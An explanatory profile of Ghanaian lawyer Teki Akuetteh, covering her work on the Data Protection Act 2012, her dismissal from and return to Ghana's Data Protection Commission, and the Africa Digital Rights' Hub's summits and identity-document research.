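# Teki Akuetteh: Ghanaian data protection lawyer and founder of the Africa Digital Rights' Hub

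## Who is Teki Akuetteh, and what part did she play in writing Ghana's data protection law?

Teki Akuetteh, who has also published as Teki Akuetteh Falconer, is a Ghanaian lawyer who specialises in information technology and telecommunications. She worked for the government on the Data Protection Act, 2012 (Act 843), which governs how organisations in Ghana may collect, use and share personal data, meaning information that can identify a person. Until July 2017, she was the first executive director of the Data Protection Commission, the public regulator that enforces the Act. She also founded the Africa Digital Rights' Hub, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Accra. In July 2025 she returned to the Commission as chair of its new board (TechAfrica News, 2025). Her career spans the Act's history so far, from its preparation to the government's current plan to replace it.

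### Education and law practice

Akuetteh holds a Bachelor of Arts in Law and Political Science from the University of Ghana at Legon and a Master of Laws (LLM) in Information Technology and Telecommunications Law from the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Both degrees are listed in her profile at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, and in *Ms. Teki Akuetteh*, her profile on the site of her own organisation, the Africa Digital Rights' Hub. Neither profile gives the years of the degrees or the date she was called to the bar.

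She is a senior partner at Nsiah Akuetteh & Co., an Accra firm that works on information technology and telecommunications law in Africa. She has also taught the Accra section of CopyrightX, a copyright course linked to Harvard Law School. Her CopyrightX biography also lists her as executive chairperson of AIM Solutions Ltd., a Ghanaian company that develops compliance software.

### The technology statutes

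Her biographies list four statutes she helped the government develop. The National Communications Authority Act, 2008 (Act 769), which only the CopyrightX biography includes, set up the body that licenses and regulates communications services. The Electronic Communications Act, 2008 (Act 775) covers electronic communications, broadcasting and the use of the radio spectrum, according to the list of statutes on file at Ghana's National Information Technology Agency (NITA). The Electronic Transactions Act (Act 772) removes legal barriers to doing business and dealing with government electronically. The fourth statute, Act 843, is the data protection law.

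All three biographies date Act 772 to 2012, four years too late. The Parliament of Ghana's *Electronic Transactions Act, 2008* (2008) carries an assent date of 18 December 2008. A Ghanaian statement to the council of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, records that Parliament passed two other communications bills, on electronic communications and the National Communications Authority, on 11 November 2008. Because the three biographies share a wrong date in almost the same wording, they very probably derive from a single text, so they count as one source for her role.

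In the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Teki Akuetteh, Africa Digital Rights Hub*, an interview with Oxford University researchers, Akuetteh described working as a consultant on a World Bank project to create "an enabling legal environment" for Ghana, which involved passing several laws. She said the project paid her because public salaries could not compete with private ones, so "the Government of Ghana had to pay me under the World Bank project".

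The project was most likely eGhana, which Ghana's Ministry of Communications ran from 2006 to 2014. The World Bank's *Republic of Ghana eGhana Project* (2016), an evaluation by the Bank's assessors, describes a component called "Enabling Environment", which was initially estimated at under $10 million but ended up costing about $19 million. The assessors judged the Bank's consultative approach particularly effective in establishing the legal framework for information and communication technology. They also noted that Ghana had begun revising its telecommunications laws before the project started, so some of the groundwork for the 2008 statutes predates the project.

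It is unclear from this how much of Act 843 Akuetteh wrote. Working on "the development of" a statute can mean drafting clauses, preparing the policy behind them, consulting the companies they will bind, or checking somebody else's draft against Ghanaian law. The last is plausible, because Akuetteh told the Oxford interviewer that she and her colleagues introduced a procurement rule under which a consultant drafting a law in Ghana had to work with a local law firm. This suggests that outside consultants probably did at least some of the drafting on projects of this kind.

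Official records give little information about who drafted the legislation. The catalogue entry for the Parliament of Ghana's *Electronic Transactions Act, 2008 (Act 772)* (2008) lists Parliament as the author, and the summary of the World Bank evaluation credits institutions and names no drafters. The government later chose Akuetteh to run the Commission, which suggests that it thought she knew the law well. She was probably a paid specialist in the government's legislative programme who had a real part in preparing Act 843, but it is not known which provisions, if any, she wrote.

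### What Act 843 requires

Ghana's *Data Protection Act, 2012* received assent on 10 May 2012 and took effect on 16 October. Most of its duties fall on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The Act lists eight principles: accountability, lawful processing, a specified purpose, further use compatible with that purpose, quality of information, openness, security, and participation by the person concerned. A controller needs a lawful reason to hold the data, must tell people what it is for, may not later use it for an unrelated purpose, and must delete it or remove the identifying details once it is no longer needed for that purpose. If an outsider gains access to the data, the controller must notify the Data Protection Commission and the people affected.

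The Act generally requires consent to process personal data, but the exceptions are broad. A controller does not need consent when a contract or a legal duty makes the processing necessary, or when the processing serves the controller's own "legitimate interest", which the Act does not define. But people have a right to object, and the controller must then stop unless another law provides otherwise.

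People can also ask what a controller holds about them and get an answer within forty days. They can have inaccurate, excessive or out-of-date records corrected or deleted. Direct marketing requires their prior written consent. They can insist that decisions significantly affecting them not be made by automated processing alone, although this right has large gaps. They can also claim compensation for damage or distress.

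The Act binds the state as well as private companies, and every government department counts as a data controller. But it has broad exemptions for national security, public order, public safety, public morality and "public interest". A certificate from the minister responsible for communications is enough to establish an exemption unless someone rebuts it, though anyone the certificate directly affects can ask the High Court to review it. "Public interest" is loose enough that it could cover almost any government database, so how far the Act limits the state depends heavily on how ministers and judges interpret the term.

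### The regulator and its powers

The Data Protection Commission is Ghana's data protection authority, the public body that administers the law. It monitors compliance, investigates complaints, keeps a public register of data controllers, issues guidance and teaches people about their rights. Its officers may enter and search premises.

On 20 October 2026, for example, the Commission objected to the public release of personal details of 1,964 Ghanaians evacuated from South Africa, including their names, signatures and records of financial help they had received. The Ghanaian Times' *Data Protection Commission calls for protection of Ghanaian evacuees’ privacy* (2026) reported that the Commission warned of identity theft and fraud, and asked the Minority Caucus in Parliament, the foreign ministry and several media houses to protect the information.

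Under the Act, this regulator depends on the government for its leadership, even though it has to police government departments. Its eleven board members are the chair, representatives of six public bodies, one industry representative, two presidential nominees and the executive director. The president appoints them all and can revoke a member's appointment by letter. The president also appoints the executive director to that post, on terms specified in the letter of appointment, and the minister may give the board policy directives.

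The Act backs its rules with criminal penalties, and a court can impose a fine, a prison term or both. Fines are stated in penalty units, and other legislation sets the value of each unit in cedis.

| Offence under Act 843 | Maximum fine (penalty units) | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an enforcement notice | 150 | 1 year |
| Processing personal data without registering | 250 | 2 years |
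| Buying personal data, or knowingly or recklessly disclosing it | 250 | 2 years |
| Selling personal data or offering it for sale | 2,500 | 5 years |
| Any offence for which the Act sets no specific penalty | 5,000 | 10 years |

The scale of penalties is odd in places. A company that never registers risks a heavier penalty than one that registers and then defies the Commission's orders. The maximum fines are also the same for a corner shop and a telephone company, so they are a weak threat to large firms, though the prison terms are a stronger one.

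### A loan app, from registration to complaint

A company in Accra that plans to lend small sums through a mobile phone app, for example, must apply to the Commission for registration within twenty days of starting business. Its application must state what personal data it will collect, from whom and why, who will receive the data, which countries it may send them to, and how it will keep them secure. It may not process any personal data until it has registered, and it must renew the registration every two years. The Act gave existing organisations three months to comply, but Data Protection Africa's *Ghana Factsheet* (2019) dates the duty to register from January 2015, more than two years after the Act took effect.

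A market trader now downloads the app. Before collecting anything, the lender has to explain what data it wants and why, whether the trader has to supply it, and what happens if the trader refuses. Name, income and telephone number are easy to justify, since the lender needs them for the loan contract. The phone's contact list is harder to justify because it contains other people's details, and the Act normally requires a controller to collect data directly from the person concerned. The lender would have to find an exception to that rule and show that the list was necessary, relevant and not excessive.

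If the app's software rejects the trader's loan application, the trader cannot use the right to challenge automated decisions, because it does not cover decisions that a controller makes while considering whether to enter into a contract. The trader still has a right to know the logic behind a decision based solely on automated processing, unless that logic is a trade secret. A lender would probably say that its scoring formula is one.

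Suppose the lender grants the loan, the trader misses a payment, and the lender messages everyone on the contact list about the debt. The trader can demand in writing that the lender stop, on the ground that the messages cause unwarranted distress. The lender has twenty-one days to reply. If it refuses, the trader can complain to the Commission, which can order it to comply. The Commission can also serve an enforcement notice stating which principle the lender has broken and what it must do. The notice normally takes effect only after the time for an appeal has run out, though in exceptional circumstances the Commission can make it apply at once. Ignoring the notice is a crime unless the lender can show that it exercised due diligence.

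Separately, the trader can claim compensation from the lender for distress, even without a financial loss. The lender is not liable if it proves that it took reasonable care to comply.

A clinic would follow the same steps, but under stricter rules about the data. The Act classes health information as "special personal data" and prohibits processing it unless the patient consents or the processing is necessary. The Act presumes that processing is necessary when a health professional with a duty of confidentiality uses the information for medical purposes.

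### Ghana among Africa's early data protection laws

Ghana passed its data protection law early by African standards, though it was not among the first. In his 2013 article *Data Protection Regimes in Africa*, Alex Makulilo counted eleven countries out of 54 with comprehensive data protection laws. The oldest was Cape Verde's, from January 2001, and the newest was Ghana's, which he dates to 10 February 2012, three months before the assent. Ghana was the only mainland country on his list with an English common-law tradition.

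The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a common framework on personal data in 2010. By March 2014, seven of its fifteen members, including Ghana, had privacy laws, according to *Harmonizing cyber legislation in the ECOWAS region* (2014), a report by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Nigeria still had only a bill. Akuetteh's biographies mention that she worked for ECOWAS "in various capacities", but not whether this included work on the framework.

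Makulilo traces part of this wave to Europe. Under the European Union directive then in force, companies could generally send personal data only to countries with "adequate" protection. Burkina Faso, Mauritius, Tunisia and Morocco sought that status. A Belgian research centre assessed all four in 2010 and cleared none, though it withheld a verdict on Burkina Faso because the country was about to change its law.

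The eGhana project was meant to create jobs in call centres, data entry and insurance claims processing, and the government hoped to make Ghana Africa's preferred destination for such work. Foreign clients would be sending in their customers' details, which probably explains why Act 843 requires anyone in Ghana who processes personal data sent from abroad to follow the data protection law of the country the data came from. The Act therefore appears to have been meant to support trade as well as to protect Ghanaians' privacy.

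The government now intends to replace Act 843. The Ministry of Communications' *Data Protection Bill* (2025) would set up a Data Protection Authority under a director general. In March 2026, the Ghana News Agency's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (2026) still described the new law as yet to be introduced, so Act 843 remained in force. Akuetteh had already returned to chair the board by then.

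## What did she do at Ghana's Data Protection Commission, and how did she leave and return?

Akuetteh has held the Commission's top two posts, first as executive director and later as chair of the board, to which the executive director reports. The communications minister ended her first appointment by letter, and she sued the government over it before returning as chair.

### Setting up the regulator

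Act 843 created the Commission in 2012, but the Commission still needed a board, an office, staff and money. Haruna Iddrisu, then communications minister, inaugurated an eleven-member board chaired by Justice Samuel Kofi Date-Bah of the Supreme Court. According to an undated Daily Post article, *Governing Board of Data Protection Commission inaugurated*, Iddrisu wanted a public education campaign on people's rights and duties under the law. He gave the example of customers who provide their details to open a bank account or book a flight without knowing how the company will use them. He also hoped that compliance would boost investor confidence, in line with the trade motive behind the Act.

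Neither Akuetteh's biographies nor the press reports on her lawsuit give the date of her appointment as executive director. She must have been appointed between May 2012, when the Act received assent, and July 2017. It was probably early in that period, since she set up the Commission and the duty to register with it dates from January 2015.

Her job was to manage the Commission from day to day and carry out the board's decisions. Under the Act as passed, the Commission can get money from Parliament, grants and donations, and its own income, and can borrow staff from other public bodies.

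In her interview with the Global Economic Governance Programme, Akuetteh said that a data protection authority needs premises, technology, competent staff and a budget for raising public awareness. The World Bank provided part of the Commission's money through the second phase of the eGhana project, which the government renamed eTransform. She said this was not enough for the work, but gave no amounts. Skilled staff were also scarce because few Ghanaians knew digital rights law in depth, and telecoms companies had hired most of those who did.

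It is hard to say how much the Commission achieved in these years. Akuetteh's interview gives no count of registered data controllers, complaints or enforcement notices. The best evidence would be the annual reports that the Act requires the Commission's board to send to the minister, along with the Auditor-General's report on the accounts. The minister must then pass the annual report to Parliament.

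### The removal and the lawsuit

Nana Akufo-Addo became president in January 2017 after defeating John Mahama, under whom the Commission had done most of its early work. That July, Akufo-Addo's communications minister, Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, sent Akuetteh a letter ending her appointment. Press reports do not give the minister's reasons.

Akuetteh sued about two years later. The exact filing date is unclear, but GhanaWeb's *Wrongful Dismissal* (2019) reported the case on 1 July 2019 and linked it to a recent Supreme Court ruling. Modern Ghana's *Former CEO Of Data Protection Commission Sued Govt After Supreme Court Ruling* explains that the court had held that chief executives of public corporations belong to the public services, that Article 195 of the Constitution governs their appointment, and that a new government cannot remove them arbitrarily. Governments in Ghana had often done so after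 winning power. The ruling made Akuetteh's case much stronger than it would have been in 2017, which is probably why she waited.

She sued Attorney General Gloria Akuffo, the communications ministry, Owusu-Ekuful and the Commission in the High Court. According to MyJoyOnline, she argued that she had got the job through the proper constitutional process and that the government had removed her unconstitutionally. She claimed that the minister's letter broke the 1992 Constitution, the Public Services Commission Act, Act 843 and the Labour Act, among other laws. She also asked the court to consider her role in setting up the Commission, and said that she had gone months without a salary before receiving compensation. It is unclear whether the World Bank project that paid her as a consultant also paid her for any of her time as executive director.

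She asked the court to declare the letter void and the appointment of her replacement unlawful. She claimed everything due to her under her contracts, with interest at the commercial rate. She also sought damages for interference with her contract, including exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a wrongdoer. She wanted the court to make anyone who had wilfully broken the law repay the state for the resulting financial loss.

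Modern Ghana reported that she also wanted her job back. GhanaWeb and MyJoyOnline do not list reinstatement among the orders, but declaring the letter void could have had a similar effect, because it would have meant that the minister had never validly dismissed her.

Act 843 gives her argument some support. The president appoints the executive director under Article 195, yet the letter came from the minister. The Act's provisions on the post do not cover dismissal and leave the terms to the letter of appointment. The Act lets the president revoke a board member's appointment by letter, and the executive director is a board member, but losing a board seat is arguably different from losing the job. The government could have replied that the minister was acting for the president, or that Akuetteh's letter of appointment allowed it to end the contract on notice. The strength of her case is hard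 to judge without the text of that letter.

The press coverage gives only her side, with no response from the defendants. There appears to be no published defence, judgment or settlement, so her claims remain unproven. It is unclear whether the case came to trial or whether she received any of the money.

### Her successor

Patricia Adusei-Poku replaced Akuetteh as executive director. Graphic Online's *Data Protection Commission gets new head*, which draws on a ministry press release, describes her as a former head of data protection for the London 2012 Olympic Games and a former global director of data protection and privacy at World Vision International, a Christian aid charity. Akuetteh's suit challenged the legality of the replacement. The reports of the suit mention no complaint about Adusei-Poku's qualifications.

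Adusei-Poku was still in the post in early 2025. She has since said that she did not make enforcement an immediate priority, because companies did not understand their duties and citizens who did not know their rights rarely reported breaches. In GhanaWeb's *Patricia Adusei-Poku shares the hard truth behind Ghana’s privacy laws enforcement* (2026), she added that the Act does not fully support extensive prosecutions and that enforcement would keep running into the same problems until Parliament amended it. She was explaining her own record, so her account may be partial, but this frank admission from a former regulator suggests that many organisations had little to fear from the Commission for much of the Act's first decade.

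### The return

Mahama won back the presidency, took office in January 2025 and then appointed Arnold Kavaarpuo as acting executive director of the Commission. According to Tech Labari's *Dr. Arnold Kavaarpuo Appointed As New Director of Ghana’s Data Protection Commission*, Kavaarpuo had nearly two decades of experience in financial technology, data protection and consumer finance, and had been president of the Ghana Association of Privacy Professionals. *Ghana’s Digital Future* (Ranjan, 2025) reports that the new communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, introduced him to the staff that March.

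The Commission has had a new executive director after both changes of ruling party since it opened. In its account of the 2025 handover, the government calls Adusei-Poku the "outgoing" director but does not explain why she left, so her case may differ from Akuetteh's. Still, such turnover is awkward for an official who has to enforce the law against ministries.

George told the staff to enforce compliance, open a regional presence and prepare to grow from a commission into an authority. He also warned that if they succeeded, they would lose people to private companies, which would want skilled staff once they had to comply. The Commission could become "a conveyor belt" that trained experts for those companies, according to the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations. Akuetteh had described much the same problem from her own years in government.

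He promised a board soon, and on 30 July 2025 he swore it in with Akuetteh as chair. Benamara (2025), in *Ghana Takes Major Step Towards Secure Digital Future with New Data Protection Board*, names ten members, among them Kavaarpuo, the human rights commissioner Joseph Whittal, the acting head of the National Information Technology Agency and a member of parliament. Three more were to join later, which would make thirteen, though Act 843 provides for eleven. The reports do not make clear who was to fill which seat. Benamara says representatives of the Bank of Ghana and the National Communications Authority were already in place, but Sowah, in *Communication Minister Charges New Data Protection Board to Deliver National Governance Framework*, a report for the government's information service, lists both bodies among those whose representatives had yet to be sworn in.

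George asked the board to start immediately on a national data governance framework, meaning common rules for how government and business manage and share data. He wanted the framework to fit Ghana's strategies for AI and the digital economy. The government hopes to make the country an AI hub for Africa. He also repeated the plan to turn the Commission into an authority with stronger powers and offices nationwide. Akuetteh pledged the board's full commitment and said that data protection "must become a core pillar of Ghana's digital future".

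He also asked the board to support a forthcoming Data Harmonisation Act, which would connect the separate databases of government bodies through a secure central exchange. This conflicts with Act 843's limits on reusing data for a new purpose. To reuse another agency's records in this way, a ministry would need people's consent, one of the Act's exceptions, such as crime prevention or national security, or new authority from Parliament, which the harmonisation law would presumably provide. The Commission would then have to regulate a system that its own board had helped to introduce.

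### What the chair decides

George asked the board to meet regularly and set strategy without micromanaging the Commission. This is close to how Act 843 divides the work.

| | Chair of the board | Executive director |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Calls board meetings and presides over them | Runs the Commission from day to day |
| Decisions | One vote on the board, plus a casting vote in a tie | Decides how to carry out what the board has decided |
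| Answers to | The president, who can revoke the appointment | The board |
| Term | Up to three years, renewable once | As the letter of appointment provides |

The board as a whole must make sure the Commission does its job properly. It keeps the accounts, submits the annual report and can give the executive director extra functions. It must meet at least once every three months, with a quorum of seven.

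The chair has little power alone. The board could decide, for example, whether the Commission should pursue government departments or private companies first, and Akuetteh's vote would count for more than any other member's only in a tie. Kavaarpuo and his staff would then pick the departments or companies, send the inspectors and deal with the replies. So it would be wrong to credit or blame Akuetteh for an inspection or warning by the Commission. Before 2017 she had the opposite role, running the office while Date-Bah chaired the board.

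Akuetteh has also led the Hub and her law firm, both of which work in the field the Commission regulates. The Act's section on disclosure of interests does not bar board members from such outside work, but a member with an interest in a matter before the board must disclose the nature of that interest for the record and may not take part in deliberating on the matter. A member who fails to disclose an interest, or who joins the deliberations despite having one, loses their seat.

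If the board discussed a client of one of its lawyer members, that member would therefore have to declare the connection and stay out of the discussion. The same would apply to Akuetteh if the board discussed her lawsuit, since the Commission was one of the defendants. The rule also matters for the other members, because the Act gives seats to several public bodies that hold a lot of personal data, including the Bank of Ghana and the Statistical Service.

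The section does not define "interest", though, or require the board to publish its disclosures, so outsiders have to trust that members are following it.

### The "year of enforcement"

The Commission's public campaign began about six months after the board took office. Kavaarpuo launched it with the deputy communications minister, Mohammed Adams Sukparu, on 26 January 2026, the date given in the Data Protection Commission's *YOUR DATA, YOUR IDENTITY* (2026). Kavaarpuo declared 2026 "a year of enforcement" and warned that institutions breaking the law would face sanctions, according to Class FM's *2026 will be a year of enforcement* (2026). He said the aim was public confidence, not punishment for its own sake.

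Members of parliament backed the campaign but doubted that the law was effective. A select committee had visited the Commission in October 2025 and heard about its operational difficulties. On 9 March 2026 the MP Abed-Nego Lamangin Bandim (2026) told Parliament that the era of leniency was over and urged colleagues with private businesses to register them. Parliament had registered as a data controller and appointed a data protection supervisor, an officer who monitors compliance inside an organisation.

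In the same debate, Patrick Yaw Boamah said that people in Ghana abused others' data without being punished, and called for reform of the Act and better training for law enforcement. Hamza Adam thought the country had enough laws and that the problem was enforcing them.

Boamah also put the fine for misusing data at about 60,000 cedis, which matches the Act's highest fine of 5,000 penalty units at 12 cedis each. At that rate, an organisation that processes personal data without registering can be fined at most 3,000 cedis. That would hardly matter to a bank, though its managers might fear the prison term. Both MPs seem to be right: the Act needs reform, and the Commission had rarely used its existing powers.

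The regional expansion is at an early stage. Acquah (2026) reported on 21 August, in *Data Protection Commission acquires vehicles to boost nationwide enforcement*, that the Commission had used its own income to buy two pickup trucks to support inspections, training and new regional offices. The Data Protection Commission's (2026) notice dates the handover to 20 February, but this is probably the wrong month, because Acquah places it on a Thursday, which fits 20 August, not 20 February. According to the notice, the trucks will help organisations that find it hard to reach the offices in Accra. Two trucks are a modest start for a country of sixteen regions. The notice also describes Sukparu, a serving deputy minister, as a member of the Commission's board, so he helps direct the regulator that has to police his own ministry.

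In a lecture on 28 October 2026, Kavaarpuo said that the Commission had registered more entities that September than in all its previous years, and that it had started with the public sector. Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty* (2026) reported the claim without a figure. If he meant all the earlier years combined, registration had been low under both Akuetteh and Adusei-Poku. He also estimated that the "Privacy is Personal" publicity campaign had reached 25 million people, which would be most of the population.

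This is progress, but registration is only the first duty under the Act, and a registered organisation can still mishandle the data it holds. Graphic Online's account of the lecture mentions no fine, prosecution or enforcement notice, so it is unclear how far the year of enforcement had gone beyond registering organisations. After the evacuees' details were released that month, the Commission issued a statement asking others to protect them, the Ghanaian Times reported.

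Kavaarpuo told the same audience that Act 843 was still under review. The law he described would require large data processors to appoint compliance officers, and organisations to assess the risks to people's data and build privacy into their systems from the start. It would cover biometrics, location data, transfers abroad and AI, and raise the penalties, which would deal with the weakness of the fines.

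Akuetteh's role in this is unclear, because the 2026 announcements came from Kavaarpuo and Sukparu. It is also unclear how far the board has got with the data governance framework. She was probably still chair in late 2026, since a full three-year term would run to July 2028 and there appears to be no report that she resigned or that Mahama replaced her, but no report from that year confirms it. If Parliament turns the Commission into an authority before July 2028, it will have to settle in the new law what happens to the present board.

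## What does the Africa Digital Rights' Hub do, and what international roles has she held?

Akuetteh founded the Africa Digital Rights' Hub, which publishes research, trains people who handle personal data and organises a yearly conference. She was still its executive director in November 2026, more than a year after she became chair of the Commission's board. She has spent longer at the Hub than she did running the Commission.

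### Founding and purpose

Akuetteh most likely founded the Hub between July 2017, when she left the Commission, and November 2018, when the Hub held its first conference. Neither the Hub's own account nor her biographies give a founding date.

The Africa Digital Rights' Hub calls itself a not-for-profit "think and action tank". GhanaWeb's *Defining Africa's Digital Future* (2025) gives its full name with the ending "LBG", for "limited by guarantee". Such a company has guarantors instead of shareholders, and Ghanaian non-profits often choose this form. The similarly named African Digital Rights Network is a separate group that studies digital surveillance and organised online disinformation, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *African Digital Rights Network*.

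Justice Date-Bah, the first chair of the Commission's board, also chairs the Hub's Executive Council. According to the Hub's profile, *Prof. Justice S.K. Date-Bah*, he taught law at universities in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, then spent almost two decades as a legal adviser at the Commonwealth Secretariat in London before joining the Supreme Court in 2003.

Akuetteh told the Global Economic Governance Programme that she set up the Hub because governments lacked offices equipped to deal with digital rights. A non-profit can bring in consultants from around the world to study a single question and quickly publish results that officials can act on. Otherwise, she said, governments often rely on World Bank projects, whose international bidding rules tend to give the work to non-Africans. She also wants civil society groups to hold governments to account when the law isn't working.

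Those two jobs are hard to combine, because an organisation that advises regulators and invites them to its events needs their goodwill, which makes it awkward to criticise them. The tie is especially close in Ghana, where the Hub's director now chairs the Commission's board. Still, the Hub urged international donors to fund the Commission in 2020, even though reports of Akuetteh's lawsuit against it had appeared the year before.

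### The Data Protection Africa Summit

The Hub's best-known activity is the Data Protection Africa Summit. Mauritius hosted the first one from 19 to 23 November 2018. Digital Watch's *First data protection summit in Africa calls for harmonisation of laws* lists AI, digital identity and gaps in data policy among the topics. Participants disagreed about whether data should stay in the country where it is collected or move freely within Africa. The Hub counts the 2023 summit as the sixth, which means it held one every year from 2018 to 2023.

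| Summit | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Mauritius | Breaking the Frontiers |
| 2022 | Johannesburg, South Africa | – |
| December 2023 | Accra, Ghana | Building Bridges for Oversight and Accountability |
| December 2024 | Uganda | Data Protection Compliance: A Catalyst for Africa's Digital Transformation |
| December 2025 | Accra, Ghana | Defining Africa's Digital Future: From Consumerism to Partnership |
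| November 2026 | Lagos, Nigeria | – |

Attendees are mostly regulators, company lawyers, officials, academics and campaigners. At the first summit, for example, a Mauritian lawyer explained what a company's contract with a cloud storage provider must contain, according to DLA Piper Africa's *Juristconsult Chambers present at the Data Protection African Summit*.

Much of the programme is made up of sessions with a speech, a panel discussion and audience questions. The Hub's report on *The Data Protection Africa Summit 2023* describes four such sessions, on generative AI, data transfers between African countries, national identity systems, and the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). The Hub had planned to hold that summit in Morocco but moved it to Accra for reasons it called "unavoidable".

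The Hub's report on the *Data Protection Africa Summit 2024* also describes practical training, in three master classes of about four hours each. One taught data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation works out how a planned system could harm people before it uses their data. At the opening ceremony, the mayor of Entebbe called for enforcement and less talk, complaining that Ugandan hospitals were sharing patients' information without consent and that loan sharks were harassing people by text message.

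The 2025 summit in Accra drew more than 500 delegates, according to *Advancing smart data privacy across Africa* by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which took part in the event. Sixteen people, including staff from data protection authorities and the Bank of Ghana, attended the GSMA's master class and worked through cases on mobile money, consent and age checks. The GSMA also joined sixteen people from regulators and industry in a private session on the difficulties of applying the law. Meetings like these may be more useful to a new regulator than the speeches, because officials can discuss their problems without an audience.

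The Hub usually has a local partner. Its partner was Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office in 2024 and Ghana's Data Protection Commission in 2025, as MyJoyOnline (2025) reported from a statement Akuetteh signed for the Hub. George, the communications minister, opened the 2025 event on behalf of President Mahama. The Information Services Department's *Communication Minister calls for active participation in Global Technology* (2025) also records speeches by Date-Bah for the Hub and Arnold Kavaarpuo for the Commission.

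Akuetteh therefore held a senior position in both partner organisations. That is not improper in itself, but Act 843's rule on conflicts of interest would have applied to her if the Commission's board considered the partnership. There appears to be no public record of whether it did.

The Hub and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission most likely organised the Lagos summit together, as the Hub and the Ugandan regulator had done in 2024. The GSMA had thanked the Hub for convening the Accra summit and, in the same article, announced that the next one would be in Nigeria. A Vanguard article republished as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) quotes Akuetteh as the Hub's executive director but names only the Commission as organiser, probably because the Commission was the host.

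### Who pays for the Hub's work

The sponsors of the 2023 summit included the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, as well as Meta, Google, the Margins ID Group and Akuetteh's own law firm. The 2024 sponsors again included Hewlett, Meta and the law firm, along with the Internet Society and the Ugandan regulator. The Hub's summit reports do not list how much each sponsor gave.

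Two of these sponsors have an obvious interest in the subject. Meta holds the personal data of a huge number of Africans. Its head of privacy policy for the region sat on the 2023 panel on generative AI, where a speaker cited the company's responsible AI principles as an example of good practice. Margins is the parent company of the private partner in the Ghana Card, the national biometric identity card, and the Hub has published a critical study of the card. The study came out three years before the sponsorship, so the money cannot have influenced it, but the Hub would have more to lose if it wrote the same report now.

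Akuetteh has warned against companies directly funding data protection authorities, because regulators must be independent. The Hub is not a regulator, so her warning does not strictly apply to it. But regulators have co-organised a summit that the companies they oversee help to fund, which comes close to the problem she described.

Foreign donors have paid for some of the research. Australia's foreign ministry funded the Hub's study of Ghanaian identity documents through a Commonwealth programme. Strathmore University in Nairobi and Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation, funded a later study of three West African countries.

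### Identity documents in Ghana's border towns

The Hub's most detailed work on how data systems affect ordinary people is *Ghana's Identity Ecosystem* (2020), to which Akuetteh contributed. Between August 2019 and February 2020 the researchers examined seven kinds of identification, from birth certificates to SIM cards. They read existing studies, interviewed people in government, business and civil society, and held focus groups with women and girls, many of them poor.

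Some participants lived close to Ghana's borders, where the same family and ethnic names occur on both sides. Gbolonyo, a 26-year-old Ewe nurr from the Volta region, had come to work in Widana, near the border with Togo. Officers doubted Gbolonyo's citizenship twice, during registration for a voter card and for the national identity card. They continued only after seeing a nursing staff card, which shows where someone works but not their nationality.

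Alhassan, 24, had better papers, but the officer kept asking whether Alhassan was "truly a Ghanaian" even after seeing a birth certificate. The names Sani and Alhassan are also common across the river in Burkina Faso. Another participant had no birth certificate and could register for a voter card only after an elderly man confirmed that she came from the community. A woman whose uncle worked as a registration official skipped the queue and went home with her card. Getting a card seems to have depended a lot on which officer an applicant met and whom the applicant knew.

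About half of the border participants had birth certificates. They said their parents had registered them to distinguish them from people across the border.

The suspicion was partly political. Border communities often vote for Mahama's party, the National Democratic Congress, while its rival, the New Patriotic Party, has long argued that foreigners inflate the voters' register. The document requirements made matters worse. Applicants for the Ghana Card could not prove their citizenship with a voter card, probably the most widely held identity document in the country. They could use a passport, but getting one generally required a birth certificate, and about 30% of births went unregistered.

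The focus groups also revealed an apparent breach of Act 843's limits on reusing data. A 17-year-old said that after she gave her details for the Ghana Card, a registration officer phoned and harassed her until her father stepped in.

This is good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often. The study doesn't give the number of participants or groups, and some of the prepared questions were leading, such as a request for examples "that make you think that it is harder for women" to get documents. The border residents quoted in the study also seem to have been registered eventually, so their accounts are mainly about delay and humiliation.

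Oduro-Marfo and Akuetteh Falconer (2021) wrote the Ghanaian part of a ten-country project on digital identity for two research groups, Research ICT Africa and India's Centre for Internet and Society. In its summary of their work, the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative mentions people who could not enrol because officials judged that they were not citizens. It also credits the government with free registration during the mass campaign, free digital addresses for homes and ways for people to challenge the use of their data.

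### Why this affects SIM cards

During the Hub's fieldwork, Ghanaians could register a SIM card with a passport, driver's licence, voter card, health insurance card or Ghana Card. The government then ordered everyone to register again, this time accepting only the Ghana Card. Re-registration began in October 2021 with a deadline of March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Ghana telcos trying to facilitate biometric SIM registrations as diverse concerns grow* (2022).

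Someone could now lose their phone number because an officer doubted their surname. They would lose much more than calls, because in Ghana a SIM card is also needed for mobile money, which people without bank accounts use to save, borrow and pay. A trader who could not get a Ghana Card might therefore lose their way of getting paid.

By late 2022 the authorities had exempted people who did not yet have a Ghana Card from the block on unregistered SIMs, according to Biometric Update's *SIM card or ID latest changes present Ghanaians with fresh bafflement*. But the exercise still showed how much had come to depend on one card, since MTN alone had faced having to deactivate 5.7 million subscribers, a quarter of its customers.

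Far more people have the card now than at the end of 2019, when the authorities had registered 5.9 million Ghanaians. By late 2025, 95% of adults were registered, according to Class FM's *Ghana nears universal ID coverage, setting pace for Africa*, though this figure comes from Margins, which has a commercial interest in the card's success. Even if it is right, the unregistered 5% may well be concentrated in places like Widana. News Ghana's *Border Citizens*, also from late 2025, reported that border residents still lacked the documents they needed to register and that the nearest office could be a full day's travel away.

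### Other research and the 2026 workshop

The Hub studied the same question beyond Ghana in *The Inclusiveness or Exclusiveness of National IDs in West Africa* (2022), which compares national identity and health insurance cards in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria. The researchers worked from laws, policies and published accounts. They found that all three governments generally wanted to include people, but that long waits, too few registration centres and officials who demanded money kept some applicants out.

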